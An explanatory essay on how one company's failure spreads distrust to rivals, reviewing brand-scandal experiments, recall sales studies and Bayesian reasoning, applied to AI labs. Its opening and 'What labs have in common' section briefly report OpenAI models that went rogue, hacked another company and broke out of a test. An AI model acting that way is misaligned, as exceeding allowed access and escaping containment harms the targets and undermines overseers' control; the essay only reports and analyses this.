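# How one AI incident spreads distrust across the whole industry

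## What it means for distrust to spread, and when it is reasonable

When a company's product fails in public, people may lose trust in that company alone or also in others that sell something similar. Researchers in marketing and finance have studied this for decades in cars, toys, food and drugs. The same question now arises for labs, the companies that develop advanced AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI, the lab behind ChatGPT, said that two of its models had hacked into another technology company, The Irish Times reported in *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026). Suppose a hospital administrator reads this news, and her hospital pays a different lab for a system that drafts letters to patients and has worked well. She has learned nothing directly about her own supplier. Should she trust it less, and by how much?

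In *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers* (2026), the blogger Rod Trent thinks that a failure at one AI lab would make most people trust every lab less. He thinks this happens because the public lumps all AI together, a mental shortcut that ignores real differences between companies. Whether distrust spreads this way is a question for evidence, but whether people who let it spread are reasoning badly depends on what caused the failure.

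### Contagion and the competitive effect

Spillover is any effect, good or bad, that one company's failure has on other companies. It includes contagion, which harms the other companies because people take the failure as evidence about them too, and the competitive effect, which helps them because customers leave the company that failed and switch to them.

The two terms come from finance. Lang and Stulz (1992), in *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, found that a bankrupt firm's competitors lost 1% of their share value on average. They lost more in industries where their shares had usually moved with the bankrupt firm's, which makes sense if investors read the bankruptcy as news about conditions the whole industry faced. Competitors gained in concentrated industries, where only a few firms could divide the lost customers.

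Distrust of consumer products usually starts with a product-harm crisis, a well-publicized event in which a product turns out to be defective or dangerous. Siomkos and Kurzbard (1994) point out in *Product-harm Crisis Management* that consumers cannot accurately judge the danger, so many think it prudent to avoid the product. Which other products they avoid depends on the category they have in mind, the group of products or companies they think of together, such as German cars, chatbots or "AI". One product can belong to several categories. *The Brand Scandal Spillover Effect at the Country Level* describes scandals that spread from one brand to a competing brand, to an industry, and even to a country's reputation.

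Its example of the last kind is Volkswagen. In September 2015 news broke that the company had rigged the emissions tests of its diesel cars. *How the Volkswagen Scandal Turned 'Made in Germany' Into a Liability*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the economists who later studied US car sales, describes three shifts among buyers. Those who gave up on Volkswagen went disproportionately to other German makes, the closest substitutes. Some buyers lost interest in diesel, which BMW and Mercedes-Benz also sold. And many avoided German cars altogether. This last shift was the largest, so the other German makers lost sales overall, but their net loss was far smaller than either the sales they gained or the sales they lost.

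Most data contain only that net figure. If a rival loses a hundred customers to fear and picks up ninety from the company that failed, its accounts show a loss of ten. Flat sales could mean that nobody reacted, or that two large movements cancelled out. To separate the two movements, the economists who studied Volkswagen had to model what buyers would otherwise have chosen, using more than six years of US sales data. Researchers can also separate them in an experiment, by asking people about the rivals directly.

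### The different things that can fall

"Distrust" can refer to several attitudes. The administrator could think worse of the lab that failed, of her own lab, or of AI as a technology. She could also use AI less or favour stricter regulation. Any of these can change without the others. A customer who switches labs has lost trust in one company but still trusts the technology. Someone else might decide that AI is useful and that the people selling it are reckless. It is also consistent to keep using a product while wanting the government to inspect it, as most airline passengers presumably do.

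In American polls, AI use and worry about AI have both risen. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of US adults use AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though the wording of the question changed in between. SSRS's *Young adults concerned about AI* reports another Pew survey, from June 2026, in which 52% said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Pew also found that chatbot use is rising in every age group, while between 61% and 65% of each group say AI is advancing too quickly.

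People also trust the makers of AI even less than they trust AI, Euronews reported in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026). Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, according to a poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* But people can want rules without trusting those who would write them. Pew found that 59% doubt that US companies can develop AI responsibly and 67% lack confidence in the government's oversight of it, according to Ground News' *Americans and AI 2026*.

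None of these surveys isolates the effect of a particular incident, but they show that a fall on one measure is poor evidence of a fall on another. The measures are still somewhat linked. The review *Trust in AI* (2024) concludes that distrust of AI carries over from distrust of the company or government that uses it, so a scandal about a lab's conduct could lower opinion of its technology even if the technology worked as intended.

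### How much distrust is reasonable

In the administrator's case, A is the lab that failed and B is her own supplier. She can work out how far to lower her trust in B with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

She begins by thinking that there is a 20% chance that the technology is hazard-prone, in a way that affects every lab. If it is, each lab has a 50% chance of a serious incident in any given year. If it isn't, each has a 10% chance. She assumes that labs have nothing else in common, so that apart from this one shared factor, bad luck at A says nothing about B. Before any news, B's risk for the year is

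0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18

or 18%, and A's is the same. Then A has an incident. Of the 18 percentage points she had given to that event, 10 came from the possibility that the technology is hazard-prone and 8 from the possibility that it isn't. So the chance that it is hazard-prone is now 10/18, or about 56%. Putting that back into the first formula gives B's new risk:

0.56 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 0.1 ≈ 0.32

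B's risk has gone from 18% to about 32%, and she has heard no news about B at all.

Now suppose investigators trace the incident to something specific to A, such as an employee who had disabled a safeguard. Then the incident is not evidence about the technology, so the 20% doesn't change and B's risk stays at 18%. If she can't tell which explanation is true and considers them equally likely, B's risk is about halfway between the two results, at 25%.

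So letting distrust spread is not in itself an error. How far it should spread depends on how likely A and B are to share the cause. Some experimenters use the term "algorithmic transference" for people's tendency to generalize from one AI system's failure to other AI systems more than from one person's failure to other people. This tendency is a bias only to the extent that AI systems are no more alike than people are.

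The same arithmetic applies to switching labs. If the cause is entirely shared, A's risk for the following year is also 32%, and a customer of A gains nothing by moving to B. She should use both, use neither, or use the one she has more carefully. A cause specific to A would give her a reason to move. Contagion therefore goes with the belief that the cause is shared, and the competitive effect with the belief that it is specific to A. When the public is unsure, we should expect some of each.

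If A gets through the year without an incident, the chance that the technology is hazard-prone drops to about 12%, and B's risk drops to about 15%. People who count every failure against the whole industry but never count an uneventful year in its favor will therefore end up too suspicious. An incident also changes the estimate less when the administrator is already suspicious. If the administrator had started with an 80% chance that the technology was hazard-prone, the incident would have raised B's risk only from 42% to 48%. So if opinion barely moves after an incident, it may be because the public already thought the technology was dangerous.

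People may not actually reason this way. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 participants a simulated AI that checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about images, with its accuracy fixed separately for each task. Within a task, participants revised their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. They also carried beliefs over from one task to the next. An estimate 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting estimate 3 to 4 points higher in the next. Unless participants knew that the AI's skill at grammar was unrelated to its skill at travel planning, carrying something over was sensible, for the same reason that the administrator's estimate for B should move, so Biswas and colleagues' claim that a rational user would start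 afresh with each task seems too strict. The study also covered only routine mistakes by one system. In earlier work that the paper reviews, a few visible errors lowered trust by more than Bayes' rule would justify, and people may react to a widely reported disaster in a similar way.

The Volkswagen case shows how hard it can be to call the spread of distrust a mistake, even with hindsight. In 2019 the INSEAD Knowledge account still described the other German carmakers as uninvolved in the scandal. But US regulators had begun testing other cars after the scandal broke, and according to JD Supra's *Daimler AG and Mercedes Benz Settle*, those tests uncovered violations at Mercedes. According to EPA's *Daimler AG and Mercedes-Benz USA, LLC Clean Air Act Civil Settlement*, about 250,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 allegedly contained undisclosed software that made their emission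 controls work less well in normal driving than in the official tests. Under the settlement, filed in September 2020, Daimler agreed to repair the vehicles and pay a civil penalty of $875 million. Daimler said it had settled without any determination that its vehicles used such devices, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *Daimler agrees to pay U.S. $1.5B*.

A buyer who turned down a diesel Mercedes in late 2015, after Volkswagen was caught rigging diesel emissions tests, was not clearly wrong. A buyer who turned down a petrol Mercedes had a weaker case, because rigged diesel tests are little evidence about petrol engines, though they may be some evidence about a company's honesty. Suspicion of diesel cars was more reasonable than suspicion of German cars, because diesel was more closely connected to the cause of the cheating.

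### What labs have in common

For AI, then, the question is which causes of failure labs share. Training methods are probably the most important. The leading labs all build large neural networks in broadly similar ways, so a fault in the method is likely to turn up at more than one of them. They also depend on some of the same suppliers of chips and computing, so a single flaw or break-in could affect several labs at once. Their testing overlaps too. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all helped run their models through ExploitGym, a suite of 898 test cases in which a model tries to exploit real software vulnerabilities. And because labs compete for the same customers, they all face commercial pressure to release early.

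Other causes are specific to one company. Each lab decides how to isolate a model during a test, who may turn off its safeguards, how closely to monitor it, and what the finished product can do without human approval. Two labs can use the same test suite but contain the model quite differently. Many incidents will have both shared and company-specific causes. A model's tendency to break out of a test might come from methods that every lab uses, while the security flaw that let it escape existed at only one lab. In that case, the estimate of B's risk should go up, but by less than the estimate of A's.

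How far distrust should spread also depends on the task. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) argues that distrust can be useful, and that an ideal user would trust a machine for some tasks and distrust it for others. If the administrator's system can only draft letters for a person to check, a break-in by an AI agent at another lab gives her little reason to distrust it. She has much more reason for distrust if her hospital is about to let the same supplier's agent work freely in its patient records. But she will seldom know what caused the break-in when she has to decide. The lab that failed benefits from describing the problem as one the whole field faces, while its rivals benefit from describing it as specific to that lab.

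Evidence on what people do in her position comes in several forms, which measure different things. An experiment can change one fact about a failure and hold the rest fixed, so it is the cleanest way to separate contagion from the competitive effect, but it usually records what people say they would choose when the choice has no consequences for them. Sales figures record real choices but show only their net result. Share prices move within days and reflect what investors expect a company to earn, so a fall may reflect lawsuits and tighter regulation as well as lost customers, as *Halo and spillover effect illustrations for selected beneficial medical devices and drugs* points out. Polls can cover the whole population and ask about companies, technology and regulation separately, but they are rarely conducted both just before and just after an incident. Researchers can use formal models to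 work out what companies would do about safety if customers and regulators assigned blame in a particular way, but these models don't measure actual behavior.

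## Experiments on brand scandals: which rivals are blamed

In most experiments on brand scandals, participants read a news story about one company's failure and then rate other companies that had nothing to do with it. The researchers vary a detail of the story between groups, such as which company failed or what went wrong. If the groups rate a rival differently, that detail is the likely reason.

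*When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?* (Roehm and Tybout, 2006) reports three experiments on when a scandal damages beliefs about a whole category or a particular competitor, and how that competitor should respond. Later researchers still build on these experiments.

### Typicality and the attribute that failed

Arway (2019) attempted to replicate the experiments and describes them in *Rival Brands' Response Strategies to Mitigate the Negative Spillover Effects*. Some of the materials concerned hamburgers and desserts, and participants gave ratings on 11-point scales. The scandal changed beliefs about the category when the company at fault was typical, meaning that it seemed to be a good example of the category. McDonald's is a very typical hamburger chain, while a seafood restaurant with one burger on the menu is a poor example of one.

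People also had to see the problem as relevant to the whole category before they blamed rivals. Contaminated beef at one hamburger chain might seem relevant because every hamburger chain buys beef. If the chain's finance director had embezzled money, customers would have much less reason to worry about eating somewhere else.

A scandal spread to a particular competitor only if people strongly associated the two companies and thought the problem could apply to both. One experiment used a pollution scandal at Nike, with Reebok as the competitor. Participants judged Reebok less likely to be involved in such a scandal when the researchers prompted them to think about how the two companies differ. How much a scandal hurts a rival presumably depends partly on how people compare the companies.

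Roehm and Tybout explain spillover with Feldman and Lynch's 1988 accessibility-diagnosticity framework. News about company A changes someone's opinion of company B only if B comes to mind when the person thinks about the news (accessibility) and the news seems informative about B (diagnosticity). Both are probably more likely when A is typical of its category, because A then reminds people of the category and seems representative of it. An attribute that A and B share mostly affects diagnosticity, because it gives people a reason to think that B could fail in the same way.

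Diagnosticity is close to what the hospital administrator estimated when she used Bayes' rule to judge how likely her supplier was to share the cause of another lab's incident. Accessibility has no counterpart in that calculation, because if a break-in at lab A is evidence about lab B, it remains so whether or not anyone has reminded her that B exists. So if accessibility matters as much as the theory implies, people will underreact when a rival with the same weakness doesn't come to mind. Typicality can also mislead them, since a company can be everyone's first example simply because it is famous, even if it works quite differently from the rest.

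### Which rivals suffer

*Systemic Attribution Explanation for Negative Crisis Spillover* (Chang and Rim, 2026) describes a 2006 experiment in which Dahlén and Lange measured how a crisis at one online bank affected people's attitudes to other online banks, their trust in those banks and their choice among them. The crisis changed how people saw online banks as a whole, but its effect on each competitor depended on how similar that competitor was to the bank in crisis.

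Trump and Newman (2016), in *When do unethical brand perceptions spill over to competitors?*, found in two studies that one company's unethical conduct hurt a competitor only if the two companies were similar. People then thought less of the competitor's ethics, and could also like it less and be less willing to buy from it. The harm was more likely to spread when people focused on the finer details of the misconduct, but not when they focused on the bigger picture.

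This result is slightly surprising, since one might expect abstract thinking to lump companies together. One possible explanation is that details tell people how the misconduct worked, and so where else it could happen. For example, someone who learns that software in Volkswagen's diesel engines recognized the test, and not just that Volkswagen lied, can see that another carmaker could have installed similar software.

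Country of origin is another kind of similarity. *The effect of the moral failure of a foreign brand* (Maher and Singhapakdi, 2017) reports an experiment and a later survey about a real product-harm crisis, with US consumers as participants and Japanese and German brands at fault. When people saw the foreign company as having failed morally, they became less willing to buy from its competitors from the same country (contagion) and more willing to buy from American ones (a competitive effect). Both effects were indirect: the moral failure changed an intermediate attitude, which predicted what people intended to buy. An indirect effect can be real without being large enough to decide whether a rival gains or loses overall. The losses for same-country rivals agree with *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2019), which found in sales data that Volkswagen's scandal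 spilled over to other German carmakers.

The damage can also reach the country's image. *The Brand Scandal Spillover Effect at the Country Level* cites earlier work in which bad news about a country's typical brands lowered people's opinion of the country. But people can only apply a category they recognize. Daniel Laufer, a marketing professor who studies how crises spread, gives the example of Americans who boycotted French products in 2003 because of France's stance on the Iraq war. French brands without French-sounding names escaped the boycott, he says in Victoria University of Wellington's *Report offers advice for avoiding 'crisis contagion'*. He also cites Trump University, which faced allegations of misleading advertising in 2016. The media linked it to other private, for-profit universities but not to public ones.

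### Whose fault people think it is

Similarity doesn't fully explain which rivals a scandal hurts, because a rival that closely resembles the failed company is easy to suspect but is also the obvious place for that company's customers to go. Chang and Rim cite research by Naumovska and Lavie in which harm to the competitor dominated as the overlap between two companies' markets grew, until beyond a certain point the competitor began to benefit. Chang and Rim therefore examined whether people blame the company or the industry.

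The researchers invented a solar panel maker, BrightMingle, and wrote a news article accusing it of advertising panels as 32% efficient when the true figure was 13%. All 209 participants read this article. Before reading it, one group read that BrightMingle had done the same thing repeatedly over several years, and another read that exaggerated efficiency was widespread in the solar industry. Participants then rated the cause on a seven-point scale, from a problem specific to BrightMingle to a problem with the industry.

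Compared with people who read only the main article, those who knew about BrightMingle's record moved 0.67 points toward blaming the company, and those who had read about the industry moved 0.60 points toward blaming the industry. Participants who blamed the industry more also thought it more likely that other solar companies had the same problem, and they trusted the industry less. A second experiment, about a failure of competence instead of honesty, showed the same pattern.

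So a scandal at a company with a bad record may harm its rivals less than a scandal at a company with a good one. This fits Bayes' rule, because repeated failures at one company suggest that the cause lies there. But the effect on trust was small. By shifting blame onto BrightMingle, its record raised trust in the industry by about 0.18 points out of seven. The experimenters controlled which articles people read but not whom they blamed. People who already distrusted solar companies might have been quicker to blame the industry, in which case distrust caused some of the blame. Every group also read about the scandal, so the experiment can show that BrightMingle's record limited the damage to its rivals, but not that they gained from the scandal.

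Rivals may also be less likely to gain when customers can do without the product for a while. Washington State University's *Food safety crises at smaller restaurant chains can hurt giants* describes an experiment in which Seo and Jang had 380 people read about an outbreak of food-borne illness at either a big-name chain, such as McDonald's or Wendy's, or a lesser-known one, such as Hardee's or Carl's Jr. Seo says people who hear about an outbreak can just stop eating out for a few days, whereas those who hear bad news about one carmaker can easily buy from another.

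I don't think there is a serious conflict between Roehm and Tybout's finding on typicality and the finding that a small chain's crisis can hurt the largest chains, although there seems to be one.

Hardee's is less prominent than McDonald's, but it is still an ordinary hamburger chain, and a small company can be a very good example of its category. Links between brands can also be stronger in one direction than the other. Arway describes work by Lei, Dawar and Lemmink in which this difference could make a crisis spread more easily one way. News about Hardee's may well remind people of McDonald's more than news about McDonald's reminds them of Hardee's.

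### When a rival should deny

When a brand is caught in a scandal, its competitors can publicly deny having the same problem or say nothing. Roehm and Tybout compared the two responses and found that a denial could help a competitor that people already suspected, but that "denial will boomerang if no spillover has occurred."

The accessibility-diagnosticity framework explains why. If customers already connect Reebok with Nike's scandal, a denial gives them new information and can correct their belief. If they don't already make that connection, the denial introduces it, and they may wonder why Reebok felt the need to speak.

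Laufer's advice follows the same logic. A company should first monitor social media for signs that people are linking it to a rival's crisis. If they are, it should deny involvement and explain clearly why the problem doesn't apply to it. If the risk of being linked is low, it should stay quiet.

In practice some customers will be suspicious and others won't, and a public statement reaches both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a denial raises the company's rating by 1 point among people who suspect it and lowers it by 0.5 points among everyone else. If a quarter of customers are suspicious, the average change is

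0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = −0.125

and the company should have kept quiet. With these numbers a denial pays only if more than a third of customers are suspicious. A company can avoid some of this trade-off by answering the customers who ask and not issuing a press release.

In three experiments reported in *Alleviating Negative Spillover of a Brand-Harm Crisis*, Yu found that "sensegiving" denials, which offered people a way to make sense of the situation, reduced the harm more than "sensehiding" denials, which withheld information. The difference tended to be larger when the two brands were closely related.

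A study of employees found weaker evidence that denials reassure people. Wang, Einwiller and Laufer (2025), in *Employee Perceptions of Crisis Spillover Risk*, asked 300 US retail workers to imagine working for a supermarket whose competitor had overcharged customers, leaked data or sold rotten meat. Some then read that their own chief executive had denied any similar misconduct, and others that there had been no response. On seven-point scales, workers rated the denial as more appropriate than silence (4.5 against 3.0) and were more willing to speak up for their employer after it (4.1 against 3.6). But those who read the denial expected only slightly less harm to their own company (4.1 against 4.3), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The workers were also guessing how the public would react, and in the scenario they heard about the denial from a colleague.

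Arway also recounts a real case, from a study by Veil, Dillingham and Sloan. In 2009 salmonella at the Peanut Corporation of America led to a huge recall, and sales of jarred peanut butter fell even though the recall didn't cover it. Peter Pan advertised that its product was safe and lost 45% of its sales, while Skippy stayed quiet and lost 54%. This fits the advice to speak up once suspicion has spread, but two brands are a very small sample. Peter Pan also had its own contamination crisis in 2007, so its customers may have differed from Skippy's in other ways.

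### From ratings to behavior

These experiments are better at showing that a particular detail changes people's opinions than at showing how much a real scandal would change them. Participants usually read one short article, often about an invented company, and answer questions within minutes. A real scandal can stay in the news for weeks while rivals, regulators and journalists offer explanations, or people can forget it within days. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that reactions to a fictional company may not match those in a real crisis.

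The questions may also exaggerate contagion. Asking about Reebok just after a story about Nike makes Reebok accessible by bringing it to mind, which is one of the two conditions for spillover. Outside the laboratory, many readers of the story would not think of Reebok at all.

A rival's rating can fall without the rival losing customers. Suppose someone rates company A at 8 out of 10 and company B at 7, and a scandal at A lowers the ratings to 3 and 6. B has suffered contagion, since this person now trusts it less. But if she still needs the product, she will now buy it from B. Experiments that only collect ratings would record harm to B even though its sales went up.

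Finally, people have been buying most of these products for years. Someone who has eaten hundreds of hamburgers has plenty of evidence to weigh against one bad story. Many people have much less experience of AI, so a single incident could change their minds more.

### Predictions for two AI companies

The table lists the conditions that seem to matter. Most entries in the right-hand column come from experiments that found less contagion, and only the country-of-origin entry comes from an experiment in which rivals gained.

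| Condition | Favors contagion | Limits contagion or favors the competitive effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that failed | Typical of the category | Atypical | Roehm and Tybout |
| What went wrong | Relevant to the whole category | Peculiar to the company | Roehm and Tybout |
| Rival | Similar to the company that failed | Different from it | Trump and Newman; Dahlén and Lange |
| Rival's country | Same foreign country | Customer's own country | Maher and Singhapakdi |
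| Background | Problem is common in the industry | Company has a record of it | Chang and Rim |
| Focus of attention | Details of the misconduct | The bigger picture | Trump and Newman |
| Customer's options | Can go without for a while | Can easily switch | Seo's explanation for restaurants |

Two hypothetical cases show what this would imply for AI. Both are predictions extrapolated from research on other products.

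Suppose the best-known chatbot maker releases a model that tells users to take dangerous doses of medicine. Trust in chatbots generally should fall, because the company is highly typical of chatbot makers and any chatbot could give bad medical advice. Makers of rival general-purpose chatbots should be hurt most, and a company that uses AI to plan delivery routes should be hurt much less. If the same company had instead secretly sold its users' conversations, its rivals would be more likely to gain, because that is a management decision, not a property of the technology. They would lose that advantage if people assumed every chatbot maker sells conversations. In either case, people who need a chatbot for work might switch to a rival even though they trust it less than before, while people who use one for fun might stop using chatbots.

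Suppose a small companion app, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner, encourages a teenager to cut off contact with his family. Other companion apps should lose trust because the app is typical of them, but it isn't typical of AI in general, so AI used for coding or medical scans should be largely unaffected. The effect on general-purpose chatbots is harder to predict, because some people use them for company too, and news about an obscure app may remind readers of a more famous chatbot. If reporters found that the app ran on a large lab's model, the connection would be explicit, and the lab would have reason to explain its part in what happened.

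If the companion app's failure lowered trust in medical AI as much as the famous chatbot's failure did, that would count against these predictions. It would suggest that people treat AI as a single category and see every company as an equally good example of it.

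## Sales and opinion after recalls of cars, toys, food and drugs

To measure how much a recall changed sales, researchers have to estimate what people would have bought without it. They usually use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in sales of the products under study with the change in sales of similar products that the recall didn't affect. They assume that sales of both groups would have moved together if there had been no recall. If sales of the products under study fall by 10% while sales in the comparison group rise by 2%, the estimated loss is 12 percentage points.

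Spillover makes the method hard to use, because it requires comparison products that the recall didn't affect, and researchers don't know in advance which those are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that German and Japanese carmakers each sell 100 cars a month, and a scandal at another German company makes ten buyers switch from German cars to Japanese ones. German sales fall to 90 and Japanese sales rise to 110, so a researcher who uses Japanese cars for comparison will report a loss of 20 cars when the real loss was 10. If the scandal had instead driven ten buyers away from each group, the same researcher would have found no effect.

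### Toys

US toy recalls more than doubled in 2007, from 38 to 82. About half concerned lead, which damages children's brains, and 95% involved toys made in China. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, studied what parents bought that Christmas. They used a market research firm's monthly estimates of infant and preschool toy sales from 2005 to 2007, based on a large panel of shoppers. Shops remove recalled toys from the shelves at once, and 78% of the recalled toys were already off sale when they were recalled. Almost any change in what parents bought therefore reflected their demand for toys that had not been recalled.

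When a company recalled one type of toy, its Christmas sales of that type fell by about 30% relative to its other types. Even companies with no recalls sold about 25% fewer toys than in earlier years.

Having no recalls protected a toy maker's sales surprisingly little. Mattel, the largest maker, had 12 recalls and its sales fell by 18%. Tomy had none, but its sales still fell by more than the market average. The economists attribute this to Tomy mostly making toy vehicles for preschoolers, as did RC2, which recalled 1.5 million wooden Thomas the Tank Engine trains and accessories in June and another 200,000 in September. Mattel sold so many kinds of toy that parents who avoided one kind could easily end up buying another Mattel toy.

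Suspicion after RC2's Thomas recalls spread to toys the recalls didn't cover. Adjusted for sales earlier in the year, Christmas sales of RC2's Thomas vehicles were down 58.5%. Sales of other companies' Thomas vehicles were down 42.9%, and sales of other companies' toys that were neither vehicles nor Thomas products were down 21%.

Mattel's recall of 967,000 Fisher-Price toys, many of them Dora the Explorer or Sesame Street characters, had a different effect. Mattel's sales of Dora figures and playsets fell by 53%, but other companies' sales of different kinds of Dora toy rose by more than 40%. Children who wanted a Dora toy could have one that wasn't a painted figure. The Thomas toys, by contrast, were all rather alike, and parents may have been unsure which ones RC2 had recalled.

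Parents seem to have cared more about whether a toy resembled a recalled one than about who made it. They may not have known who made it, since many would not have connected Fisher-Price with Mattel, and the sales data can't show whether parents didn't know or didn't care. Freedman and colleagues cite two studies of car recalls from the early 1980s that found a similar pattern. Demand fell for the recalled model and for similar-sized cars from other makers, but not for the recalling company's other cars.

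The 25% loss for blameless companies is the study's most striking number and its least certain. The recalls may have affected the whole industry, so the economists had no unaffected toymakers for comparison and compared 2007 with earlier years instead. Total Christmas sales of infant and preschool toys were 13% lower than in 2006. The fall reaches 25% only after an adjustment for a strong first quarter, which assumes the strong sales would have continued.

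The economy was also weakening. The economists point out that book sales were flat and video game sales rose by about 43%, which counts against a general slump in spending. Video games may have taken some of the money, though they are not an obvious substitute for infant toys. A government survey of household budgets found that quarterly spending on toys, games and related goods rose from $122 to $168 over the same period among families with children headed by a college graduate. That category is much broader than preschool toys, but the increase fits the idea that some parents lost trust only in cheap toys and bought fewer, more expensive ones.

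Public opinion at the time was consistent with the sales data. In a Harris poll of 2,565 US adults in October 2007, 33% said they would buy fewer toys that season because of the recalls, and 45% said they would avoid toys from China. When Freedman and colleagues published the study in 2012, they still reported large losses for companies without recalls, and no spread of losses to a recalling company's toys that were unlike the recalled ones. An industry-wide loss therefore seems likely, but 25% is probably a high estimate.

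### Cars

Carmakers also suffer from each other's recalls, possibly in part through online complaints. *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media* (Borah and Tellis, 2016) examined 48 car models during a series of recalls. The study tracked online posts about Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Chrysler cars for about 18 months, ScienceBlog reported. It used vector autoregression, which predicts complaints about each car model from earlier complaints about that model and the others. It is a sign of contagion if complaints about a Toyota help to predict later complaints about a Honda.

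Borah and Tellis found that between 67% and 74% of the effect of negative posts about a car brand reached at least one other brand, according to the American Marketing Association's *Brands May Suffer Impact from Rivals' Bad Press*. A 1% rise in concerns about a rival model was associated with a loss of $3.8 million, or 1.9%, in monthly sales revenue. However, complaints about a recalled car increased sales of its nearest rival from another country. Borah and Tellis also found that advertisements apologizing for a recall hurt both the company that ran them and its rivals, perhaps because the advertisements reminded people of the defect.

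The estimate of lost sales can only apply to small increases in complaints. Complaints can easily double during a recall. If every 1% rise in complaints cost a rival 1.9% of its revenue, a doubling would cut that revenue by nearly three-quarters, which is hard to believe for a car that had not been recalled.

A more basic problem is that complaints about one car can predict complaints about another without causing them. A television report on car safety might prompt both, or the cars might share a faulty part. After Toyota's recalls over accelerator pedals, General Motors (GM) offered Toyota owners an extra $1,000 to switch. Fang, Astvansh and colleagues (2024) note that some of the GM brands advertised heavily at the time used the same pedal as Toyota. A GM driver who complained about a sticking pedal that month might have been influenced by Toyota customers' worries, or the pedal might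 have been faulty.

The Volkswagen scandal has a clearer starting date because the news broke suddenly in September 2015. Bachmann and colleagues combined difference-in-differences with a model of how buyers choose among cars. They estimated in 2023 that the scandal lowered the value buyers placed on other German makers' cars by $2,057 on average, and that this spillover cut those makers' annual US sales by 34.6%.

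That is an enormous effect, but it isn't how far sales actually fell, because customers leaving Volkswagen offset much of the loss.

A simple comparison with non-German cars would count any buyer who moved from BMW to Lexus twice, as with the Japanese cars above. Modelling buyers' choices can correct for this, but the result then depends on the model. In a 2017 version of the paper, Bachmann and colleagues put the net loss at about 105,000 vehicles worth $5.2 billion, and thought a move away from diesel had added to it. In a 2021 version, the diesel effect had almost disappeared. Anything else that hurt German makers in particular after September 2015 would also distort the estimate. For instance, cheap petrol may have drawn buyers toward the pickups and large SUVs that American companies sold.

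If the later versions are right about diesel, American buyers cared more that a car was German than that it was a diesel, although diesel was the better clue to whether a car had the same problem. But few Americans bought diesel cars, so even a sharp loss of trust in diesel could not have changed total sales much.

### Food

Cleeren, van Heerde and Dekimpe (2012), in *Rising From the Ashes*, followed thousands of households through sixty recalls of groceries and similar products in the UK and the Netherlands between 2000 and 2007. The cases included salmonella in Cadbury chocolate, glass in Olvarit baby food and bursting bottles of Bacardi Breezer. For each recall, the researchers compared each household's purchases of the recalled brand and of the whole category in the year before and the year after.

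Each recall covered an entire country, so there were again no unaffected shoppers to compare with, and anything else that changed over those two years could be mistaken for an effect of the recall. The researchers checked whether sales had already been rising or falling before the recall, and this made no difference to their results. They wanted to explain why some brands and categories fared better than others, rather than estimate an average loss. The study is therefore a fairly good guide to when contagion is worse, but a poor guide to how large it usually is.

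Households bought more in the category when the company publicly accepted blame than when it didn't. This agrees with Chang and Rim's experiment on the solar panel maker, where blaming the company protected trust in the industry. But the admission itself may not explain the difference. Cadbury acknowledged that its salmonella came from its own production process, while Bacardi attributed the bursting bottles to its packaging supplier. A supplier may well sell bottles to other drinks companies. Categories might have recovered better after an admission because the fault was confined to one company, rather than because the company admitted it.

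After a company admitted blame, advertising across the category became less effective, which hurt rivals too. The researchers suspect that shoppers saw rivals' campaigns as opportunistic. Wide newspaper coverage made advertising more effective and shoppers more sensitive to price, but coverage by itself had no clear effect on category purchases. In the toy study, by contrast, a company's sales of the recalled type of toy fell only when at least ten newspaper stories appeared in the month after the recall. The toy recalls with over a hundred stories were all Mattel's, so it's hard to separate the effect of coverage from effects specific to Mattel.

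Cleeren and colleagues also report that the heaviest users of a category cut back the most, which they interpret as a sense of betrayal. But a household that buys an unusual amount of chocolate one year will, on average, buy less the next even if nothing goes wrong, because some of the first year's chocolate was for a special occasion such as a wedding. The study measured heavy use in the same year it used as its baseline, so the drop it found would include some of this ordinary decline.

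Mackalski and Belisle, in *Measuring the short-term spillover impact of a product recall*, used difference-in-differences to study Land O'Lakes' 2003 butter recall. Other Land O'Lakes products and supermarkets' own brands lost sales, but competitors' brands did not. Shoppers may have guessed that the same dairies made the supermarkets' butter. Retailers keep such arrangements secret, as Cleeren and colleagues point out, so shoppers can usually only guess. The study's main weaknesses are that it covers a single recall over a short period and that any comparison product that gained customers from Land O'Lakes would make the losses look larger than they were.

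The Chinese milk scandal of 2008 greatly reduced exports even for firms whose products weren't contaminated. Producers had sold milk and infant formula containing melamine, an industrial chemical that can cause kidney stones and that makes watered-down milk appear to contain more protein. Bai, Gazze and Wang (2019), in *Collective Reputation in Trade*, combined export records for individual Chinese firms with official inspection results. Relative to the national industrial trend, the export revenue of firms with contaminated products dropped by 84%. The drop for firms without contaminated products was 64% as large, or about 54%.

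Firms that passed the government's inspections did no better than firms that nobody had inspected. If buyers had trusted the inspectors, passing should have helped those firms a great deal. The administrator in the earlier example would lower her estimate of her supplier's risk if an inspector she trusted had just found nothing wrong. She would learn very little from the result if she thought the inspector had missed the original problem or had reasons to protect the industry.

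Several governments restricted imports of Chinese dairy products after the scandal, so some of the lost exports had nothing to do with shoppers' opinions. Regulators caused this part of the spillover, which could affect even firms that had passed inspections. Comparing dairy exports with a national trend is also risky, because the global financial crisis hit in the same months and may have affected dairy more or less than other exports. Bai and colleagues, who published the study in 2022, described the spillover in their summary as sizable.

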